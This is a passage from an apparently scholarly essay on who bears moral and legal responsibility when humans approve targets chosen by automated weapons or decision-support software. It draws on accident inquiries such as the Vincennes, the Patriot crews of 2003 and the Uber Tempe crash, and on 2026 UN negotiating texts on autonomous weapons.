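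This is a fair reply, and it makes surveys relevant to the concept, but how much they count depends on what produced the answers. Mark Alicke (1992) described a driver who was speeding home when he had an accident. People were more likely to name him as its main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although the cocaine contributed no more to the collision than the present did. Most people would probably not defend this difference if someone pointed it out, so it is poor evidence about causation.

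The judgements in Beckers's study are harder to dismiss, because participants had noticed that the driver was less able to act. They may have thought that the driver could still have done something, or that anyone who agrees to supervise a car accepts a duty to be ready. The second thought, a form of tracing, fits a driver who bought the car much better than a conscript assigned to a console. If participants had this in mind, they disagree with philosophers about the facts of the case but share their concept of blame.

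It would be arbitrary to rely on surveys to show that the approver is responsible but ignore participants' judgments about machines. Kneer and Christen's participants held the weapon itself responsible, and Faas and colleagues think theirs treated the AI as a moral agent, which conflicts with most philosophical accounts.

A more useful survey would show people versions A and B side by side, because someone who reads only that "the operator approved the attack" may imagine the operator in version A and judge accordingly. If people still blamed both operators equally after learning that one had a video and several minutes to decide, while the other had two words and a number, that would be evidence against the control and knowledge conditions.

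## Accident investigations and reports from wars

Nobody died in the experiments, and the participants knew nobody would. After some real accidents, official investigators reconstructed, almost second by second, what the person in charge of a machine could see and do before other people died.

### The captain of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, tracked aircraft but could not identify their type, and it did not propose the airliner as a target, so the captain, Will Rogers, was not approving a machine's choice. But like the operator in version A, he and his crew had accurate data available.

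Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, reported in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He found that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off and stayed inside a civilian air corridor. The crew of the Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

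The crew had made two mistakes. As the airliner took off, a sailor pointed at it the equipment used to request identifying codes from aircraft. The equipment did not track aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept signaling for codes around the airfield, which military aircraft also used. It picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the sailor attributed the code to the airliner. Later, another sailor repeatedly reported that the airliner was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to what he already believed.

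Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. He was using his large display to follow the gunboats, and it could not show altitude, so he relied on his air-warfare officer to tell him about the aircraft. He could have held his fire. When the officer wanted to attack at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic signals that confirmed a fighter. American ships sent several radio warnings and got no answer.

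By the time the aircraft was ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide. He could still have asked someone to check the altitude, but waiting much longer seemed dangerous. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark, in 1987, commanders in the Gulf had received revised rules stressing that they did not have to let an attacker shoot first.

The air-warfare officer is closer to the operator in version A, though he had far less time. He passed on the shouted reports without checking his own console, which showed the correct altitude. He told the inquiry he had no reason to doubt the people who made the reports. Fogarty recommended no action against anyone, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, sent the officer a private letter of censure for passing on the reports unchecked. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs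 of Staff, also thought the officer was not culpable, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into an area of combat.

Crist thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and not answering. If Crowe was right, the officer was at fault for not checking, but checking would probably not have saved the passengers. The officer also had a partial excuse. Fogarty found that his other duties, which included radio reports on both the sea battle and the air picture, had made him less able to assess the aircraft himself.

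Some of this goes back to Rogers's earlier decision to move his best air-warfare officer into the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check on the reports. Crist thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If so, that decision does not make Rogers blameworthy for what followed. But all these judgements came from inside the chain of command. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and the admiral in charge of the American force in the Gulf had agreed to the attack beforehand.

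Fogarty also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The people who relayed the data to Rogers made the attack more likely. But Aegis alone would not have cleared the airliner. Crowe pointed out that even without the mistaken identification, the crew would have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile".

### The Patriot crews of 2003

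During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the machine had misidentified. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Both crew members died. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its self-defence rules. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed. The Register (2004) reports that Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

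Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 paper for CNAS, an American defence think tank, by a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s. MIT Technology Review reports that the crew see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Like the operator in version B, they depend heavily on the machine's label.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and likewise noted that operators had learned in training to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

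The crew could have held their fire, and the British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had. But the crew had no way of knowing this, and a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar while they waited. They also could not easily ask anyone else. The Register reports that they lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly, and the Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters. The operator in version B is equally alone but is in no danger from the lorry, and so has less excuse for firing.

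A low error rate can also be misleading. In thirty days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only the two aircraft that were shot down, it was wrong about one flight in 20,500, but two of its eleven alarms, or 18 per cent, were false. The US Army Research Laboratory likewise reports that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire. A crew who knew only how rarely the software misclassified an aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

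The Army had some warning that the Patriot system positively identified too few aircraft. Earlier tests and exercises in the region had shown this, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board said it was no surprise that the friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly, and was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it.

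None of these inquiries singled out the crews for blame. US Central Command concluded that the crew who attacked the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This seems fair, since the crew had one minute and a single label, which they had been ordered to trust. The people who wrote the procedures had much more time and could have learned about the identification problems from the exercises.

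The Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, and the Defense Science Board called for more control by operators. Manual operation would do little by itself, because a crew that saw the same icons and had the same minute to decide would still be in the position of the operator in version B. The board also recommended new displays, software and training, which would matter more if they helped crews recognise a mistake.

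### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was like that of the operator in version C, because the car drove itself and she had to watch the road and take over if something went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in such a situation, partly to avoid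 braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver instead. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without the alert. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the collision. Vasquez had about one second, because she had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her video streaming account was playing a television show throughout the drive.

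Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time. In court, her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, according to Fox News. If this was true and Uber expected drivers to read messages on the road, the company would share the fault for her looking away, though she would still have known that her main task was to watch the road.

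*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, rightly questions whether it was reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. But the NTSB's estimate does not depend on an instant response, because a driver who had been watching would have had several times as long to respond as she did.

Uber's managers had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, they had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. They had also arranged for Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the camera facing each driver, but they knew about the problem because they had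 caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

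### Whether the operators were moral crumple zones

Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Nobody has to plan this, because an accident report naturally traces the accident back to the person at the controls.

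Operators who have little control over a machine are not always blamed for its mistakes. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had very little control, the machine made the original mistake, and the official inquiries mostly criticised the equipment, the procedures and the training. Perhaps military investigators are reluctant to blame soldiers who did what their training required, because other soldiers might then hesitate to do the same.

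The early reports on the Vincennes fit Elish's idea better. In 1988 Time reported that the Navy's leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that according to leaked findings the blame would fall on its operators. But Aegis's data were accurate and people misread them, so blaming the crew was not simply a way of protecting Aegis. The designers were also partly at fault, because the large display did not show altitude and the identification equipment stayed pointed at the airfield unless someone moved it. Fogarty recommended reconsidering both features. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the Pentagon eventually admitted that "mistakes were made on board Vincennes that day" but punished nobody.

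The Tempe crash comes closest to a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez was the only person a court punished. But she had more control than Elish's description implies. She could have put her phone away and watched the road, which would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, so she had some reason to expect another uneventful trip, but she could still have looked up. She was negligent, and calling her a moral crumple zone would be misleading if it implied that she was innocent.

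The court's decision also doesn't show that only Vasquez was to blame. The managers who removed the second person and left the recordings unwatched had months to think about those decisions. They could deserve more blame without Vasquez deserving less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. The idea of a moral crumple zone is most useful as a warning against closing an inquiry once investigators have found a careless operator.

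### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Investigators could reconstruct these accidents because ships and cars record data and governments published some of the results. Reports from recent wars depend much more on what participants say. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an article in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that at one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Lavender did not fire anything, so by the usual definition it would be a decision support system.

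According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at that stage and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. Officers mainly checked whether the target was a man.

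If this account is accurate, the check could have caught very few mistakes. It would have removed women the software had marked wrongly, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An error rate of 10 per cent across all 37,000 names would mean that the software marked about 3,700 people by mistake, though this is not an estimate of how many of them the army attacked.

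The officers would also have known about the risk, so it would be hard for them to plead ignorance. It is less clear how much they could have done about it. An officer who was free to open the underlying evidence but didn't would resemble the operator in version A. One whose commanders expected a decision within seconds would be closer to the operator in version B. Commanders who knew of the error rate and chose this check anyway would have a weaker excuse than either officer, because they had more than 20 seconds to decide.

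The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the relevant criteria. Both sides agree that a database existed and that people were supposed to check its output, but they disagree about what it did and how seriously people checked. The requirement to examine each target independently does not show how long analysts spent doing so.

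Little that has become public since then settles the dispute. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, claims that people have already been seen rubber-stamping AI recommendations in Gaza, but offers no further evidence. As far as is publicly known, no independent investigator has examined the military's records of individual approvals. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent therefore still rest on the testimony of a few officers, whose accounts may be accurate for one unit or period but not for the whole war.

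### What a number of strikes says about review time

Even that kind of testimony is missing for the American strikes on Iran in early 2026. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes this pace partly to AI-assisted systems. Neither the claim nor the article explains how people reviewed the targets, how long they took, or which steps the software performed.

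It is tempting to divide 24 hours by 1,000 and conclude that somebody approved a target every 86 seconds. Targets may indeed have been hit at about that rate, but many people can review different targets at the same time. If N reviewers are working at any moment during a period of length T, and each of n targets needs one review, the average time available per target is

t = N × T / n.

The table applies this formula to the strikes on Iran and to a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The numbers of reviewers are invented.

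| Reviewers working at any moment | Iran: 1,000 targets in a day | Ukraine: 12,000 assets in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |

Armed forces often prepare lists of fixed targets, such as air bases, long before a war, so people may have spent days reviewing a target that a missile hit in the first hour. They may have spent only a few seconds on a mobile launcher that software found that afternoon. An average review time would hide this difference, which matters most to anyone who was near the launcher.

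Several people may examine the same target in turn, and they may reject many targets that the count of strikes leaves out. One approval may also cover several targets. The number of strikes is informative only alongside these details. For example, if Central Command disclosed that five people had reviewed all the targets on the day of the strikes, they could have spent at most about seven minutes on each.

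Avengers, the Ukrainian system in the table, analyses video from drones and cameras but does not fire. People validate its targets and decide which weapons to use. According to The Cipher Brief, officials say it is meant to filter information for human judgement, not replace it. The Cipher Brief asks when validation at this volume becomes nominal because tired analysts can no longer examine what they approve. This is a reasonable worry, but the article does not report how many analysts there are, how long they take or how often they reject a target. It also says that AI and cheap drones have cut the time from spotting a target to attacking it from days to minutes. Much of that reduction could come from faster communication rather than faster decisions.

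Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, however, can detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. As with the C-RAM gun, the targets are machines, so a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander. When nobody approves the individual interception, questions about responsibility would concern whoever set the rules and was supervising.

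Some attacks on people reportedly had no human approval either. The manufacturer of ten Ukrainian drones says they killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut after software had identified the targets. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy fuel tanks at a petrol station. These attacks resemble version D and are not evidence about approvers' responsibility, since nobody had to approve the final choice of target.

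### Hindsight, missing successes and secrecy

Investigators know how an accident ended, which can make the right decision look more obvious than it was. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove towards a colleague standing where Herzberg had walked, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew someone would be there. The NTSB partly allowed for this kind of problem by assuming that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve.

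Memories are also unreliable. In his first public account of the Vincennes attack, Crowe said the airliner was diving outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's data tapes contradicted him. Without those tapes, the inquiry would have relied mainly on a crew who sincerely remembered an attacking fighter. To judge its approvers fairly, an army would need to record what was on their screens.

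Inquiries follow disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often supervision works. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg died, and nobody counted how often a driver had prevented a collision there. Some near misses are known only from anecdotes. The Register, for example, quotes someone who remembered a technician from Patriot's manufacturer bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!" Calculating how often approvers catch mistakes requires knowing how many wrong targets they saw and how many of those they rejected, and three disasters cannot provide either number.

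Governments also keep much of the evidence secret. The published version of the Vincennes inquiry leaves out most of the rules of engagement, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. Even with access to secret data, the board often could not determine exactly what had gone wrong. Armed forces have an interest in withholding embarrassing records, but they may also have good reasons not to reveal how their weapons identify targets.

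A complete record of one disaster still would not show whether people would have done better without the machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to show that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and Ramos immediately told his commander that he himself had made the decision and was responsible.

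Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to decide whether to kill. His experience is compatible with both views and cannot show how often either arrangement would fail. An army could measure that by giving similar platoons the same recorded situations, some with the software and some without, and counting how many fired at the wrong people.

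## Legal and policy texts, and the responsibility of commanders, designers and states

Even with a full record of what was on the screen, an inquiry into the attack on the lorry would need a standard for judging the operator. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides one. It requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

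Whoever approves a target seems to decide upon the attack, so this duty plausibly falls on the operators in versions A and B. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. In version A, the operator could feasibly look carefully at the video. In version B, the operator had nothing to check the label against, so the duty required little more than rejecting targets they had reason to doubt. It required more of the officers who planned the operation, since they could perhaps have supplied a picture. But the article does not require armies to have an approver or specify what an approver must be able to see.

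### Retained responsibility and appropriate judgement

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In November 2019 they endorsed a list of principles from their group of experts, including that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states agreed on no more than this because they did not agree on what human control required.

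The principle does not specify who is responsible or what a person must do to be responsible. The experts reasoned that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Sparrow would agree, but he concluded from the same premise that nobody might be responsible. The principle makes more sense as an instruction to states to organise attacks so that somebody can fairly answer for them. An army that puts a conscript in front of the screen in version B has probably not done this, but the principle contains no test that the army would fail.

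The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last reissued in 2023, requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department decides what is appropriate for each weapon and mission. The directive therefore requires someone to exercise judgement, but that person could be the officer in version D, who does so when choosing the district and the hours. The presence of an approver who sees two words and a number does not by itself satisfy the directive, though the department could decide that so little judgement was appropriate for a particular mission.

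"Meaningful human control" became the main alternative after the campaign group Article 36 began promoting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute its popularity partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which let governments with different views use the same phrase. The phrase also let diplomats put off defining autonomy, which had proved difficult. British doctrine at the time counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent". No existing weapon can do that, so a British promise to keep such weapons under human control would not have restricted any existing weapon. Israel's Harpy NG is autonomous by the American definition, because it can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars and attack them without further human input.

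### How the negotiating text changed in 2026

From 2024 to 2026, the expert group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, 18 December version) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. They should also train operators in the weapon's limitations, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

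These measures would help the operator in version B a good deal, since he has no understandable interface and may not know that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes. But the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator's intervention. In den Bosch explained on the last day of the talks that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. A drone that could attack by itself would therefore be covered even while its orders required approval. The draft would not cover a drone that could not fire without approval, however hasty the approval, or a decision support system. It therefore omits some of the arrangements in which a hurried approver is the only safeguard.

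In den Bosch also clarified that choosing a "specific group of targets" means that the people planning the attack determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as autonomous. By this test, the officer in version D, who authorised attacks on rocket launchers in a district, did not choose the lorry. The brigade that sent drones after a tank formation did choose its targets, although this doesn't settle what happens once the tanks have scattered.

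At the expert group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, participants argued at length over In den Bosch's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows why the word order mattered. Israel supported the change, arguing that the old wording suggested a human had to control the system continuously, when humans could also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation. The United Kingdom argued that control by humans was only one of the controls that might be needed, and that states should not focus too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

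The year before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Wood's anti-tank weapon showed that they sometimes can, if the limits match the weapon's known errors. Bangladesh asked that human involvement not become "merely remote or procedural", which would rule out approval by someone who doesn't know about those errors.

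Singapore opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is a reasonable objection to requiring constant control of such a weapon, but it is also a reason not to count a veto that lasts a few seconds, like the one in version C, as control.

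The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a position between these. It told the group that existing law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. The restriction would reduce that danger but would not have saved the farm workers, because the drone was searching for a rocket launcher, which is military by nature.

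The drafts also changed what users had to know. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December text no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. By the summer, the draft again included a requirement with these four terms. But the December text had also asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". In another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that this is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would ask states to ensure only that they can be understood.

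This small change in wording resembles the dispute over what "should have known" means. If an army publishes the classifier's error rates in a manual, an approver can understand them, and one who had time to read the manual but didn't may be to blame for not knowing. Meeting the revised wording would not show that the approver knew the error rates. The wording would also be of little use to a conscript who was never given the manual, unless "can be understood" means understandable to the particular person at the console.

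Before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, Turkey stated that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide what form human control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. If each state can decide what human control means, a government could describe version B as human control without contradicting the agreed wording.

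In November, the treaty's Review Conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

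None of these UN or American texts requires a person to approve each attack. The December draft comes closest to demanding real judgement, because it requires those responsible for a weapon's use to be able to anticipate and control its effects, but much of its detail only says what states "should" do. The requirement for an approver therefore comes mostly from governments' own policies, and governments are free to decide how much judgement the role involves.

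### Why command responsibility fits a machine poorly

If the approver could do very little, the commander is a natural person to consider next. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. For military commanders, it has three main elements under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The commander must have had effective control over the forces, which means a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Finally, the commander must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

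The doctrine of command responsibility fits the case of a general who hears that his troops are shooting prisoners and does nothing, but not that of a drone's commander, because a drone cannot commit a crime. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains that criminal liability requires intentions, and that AI systems have only functional states that respond to inputs. The commander therefore has no crime by the drone to prevent, and nobody can punish the drone.

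The element of effective control fits best. Before take-off, the officer in version D could restrict the drone more strictly than most officers can restrict a soldier, though she could do nothing once it was in the air. The knowledge element fits less well, because an officer who knows that six in every hundred labels are wrong knows that mistakes are likely but does not necessarily know that crimes are likely.

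Adding an approver gives the commander a human subordinate, but this may not help the prosecution. The operator in version B honestly believed the lorry was a rocket launcher, and the war crime of directing attacks against civilians requires intent. If the operator committed no crime, the commander is not liable for failing to prevent one. An army that shows its approvers less information therefore makes honest mistakes more likely and its commanders harder to convict on this basis.

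Commanders can still be held responsible for what they did themselves. The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Using the weapon in those circumstances would break the rule whether or not a subordinate commits a crime. That seems a better way to hold the officer responsible for choosing to use software that confuses farm loads with launchers in a farming district.

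The state may still be liable when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may require it to pay compensation for violations. Compensation could help the driver's family, but like the American payments after Robert Bales's shootings, it would not show who was to blame.

### Miller's account of joint responsibility

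Miller thinks that moral responsibility for an attack usually belongs to several people. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts conclude that he is burying one, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each performs a different action, but they share an aim that none could achieve alone, which is to kill the man if and only if they know he is burying a bomb. Miller calls this a joint action, in which each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

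Miller does not use "responsible" to mean only blameworthy, and he thinks the people in this example probably deserve praise. He also denies that a superior's authority necessarily removes a subordinate's moral responsibility. In his view, operators choose to pull the trigger and should refuse if the attack would be unlawful, but their responsibility may be diminished.

In Miller's example, the operator relies on analysts who have studied the pictures and answer for their conclusion. When software selects a target, Miller still wants a human analyst to verify it, for instance with close-up images. In version A, one person does both jobs and has the video needed to do them. In version B, the army has removed the analyst, and the operator takes the analyst's place without having the analyst's evidence. The software cannot take that place because, on Miller's account, it has no moral aims to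 share.

Miller also distinguishes three kinds of weapon with a human on the loop.

| Situation | What the human can do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time and information in every case | Make an informed decision about each target and override the weapon | Operators, analysts and commanders, for their own parts and jointly |
| A mass attack, with no civilians nearby | Stop the whole engagement before or during it, without judging each target | The operator, for failing to stop it when required; the commanders, for deploying the weapon |
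| A single attacker, with too little time | Press the override, without a basis for an informed decision | The commanders who decided to deploy the weapon |

Version C is closest to the third situation, if even an attentive operator could not judge the target in a few seconds. Miller thinks deployment could be justified in that situation, but only in a dilemma where failing to destroy a real attacker would result in a massive number of civilian deaths. He distinguishes an override that is physically possible from one that people can use sensibly, but the usual definition of "on the loop" covers both.

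The lorry attack is difficult for this account because the people who took part did not achieve their shared aim. They meant to destroy a launcher but killed three people at a farm. Miller extends responsibility to the foreseeable consequences of using force, which covers mistakes of a known kind. But not everyone involved could foresee the same things. The engineers may have known about the pipes while the conscript did not, and taking part in the same action does not give him their knowledge.

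Chain-of-command accounts have a similar problem. The defenders of the moral gambit insisted that a person's responsibility be justified by what they did and fair given what they knew. Holding a rank or belonging to a crew does not guarantee that both conditions are met. A collective account can also make it easier for people to blame one another, as the experiments on giving and receiving orders suggest they might. Miller's version is less open to this than most because it assigns responsibility to individuals, not only to "the army". He suggests that a whole unit might sometimes be criminally liable, with heavier punishment for its commanders, but a court would then have to avoid punishing members who had no part in the failure.

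The same account shows why the responsibility of others need not reduce the approver's. Suppose two operators in version A both had to approve, and neither looked at the video. Each was as careless as if they had been alone, and the engineers' mistake does not change that. Miller counts designers and manufacturers among those responsible if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable a weapon was. They can share responsibility without reducing that of the people who used it.

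Other people's actions affect the approver's blame when they change what the approver could see or do. The operator in version B has an excuse because there was no picture. The operator would have the same excuse if a storm had cut off the video and nobody was at fault. If the army left the picture out to save money, the army is more blameworthy, but the operator isn't excused any further.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, goes further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), claiming that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is plausible for an approver but too strong as a general claim, because a commander who knowingly releases a weapon that nobody can control is to blame for what it does because he gave up control.

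Miller thinks institutions can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles, since a new role can create moral duties that nobody had before. If he is right, a gap that remains is often the institution's choice. An army that could have assigned a trained analyst to each drone but chose not to cannot claim that the technology made it impossible to hold anyone responsible. But it must also give the analyst time and evidence. Otherwise, the case is the same as version B except for the operator's title.

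### Arrangements that would make approval count

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human controller from the debate about autonomous weapons. As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. As an "accountability attractor", the person can be held responsible if the law is broken. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent rather than a machine makes decisions about human lives.

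The first role requires control and enough knowledge to recognise a malfunction. The operator in version A can fill it, but the operator in version B cannot, because they can stop the drone but cannot see when it has malfunctioned. The third role requires the person to understand that people may die and to weigh that. A screen showing two words and a number does little to encourage this.

The second role is dangerous alone, because an army can direct blame at someone simply by putting them at the console. A person who filled only this role would be a moral crumple zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this by requiring all three roles for every weapon, although the kind of control needed to fill them can vary. They would require a high level of human control by default and allow less only for specific weapons and uses that states had agreed on. Such an agreement might cover Israel's Iron Dome,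 which shoots down incoming rockets and whose autonomy has gone largely unchallenged. States would find it harder to agree on weapons like the Harpy NG, because civilians may come into view during its nine hours in the air.

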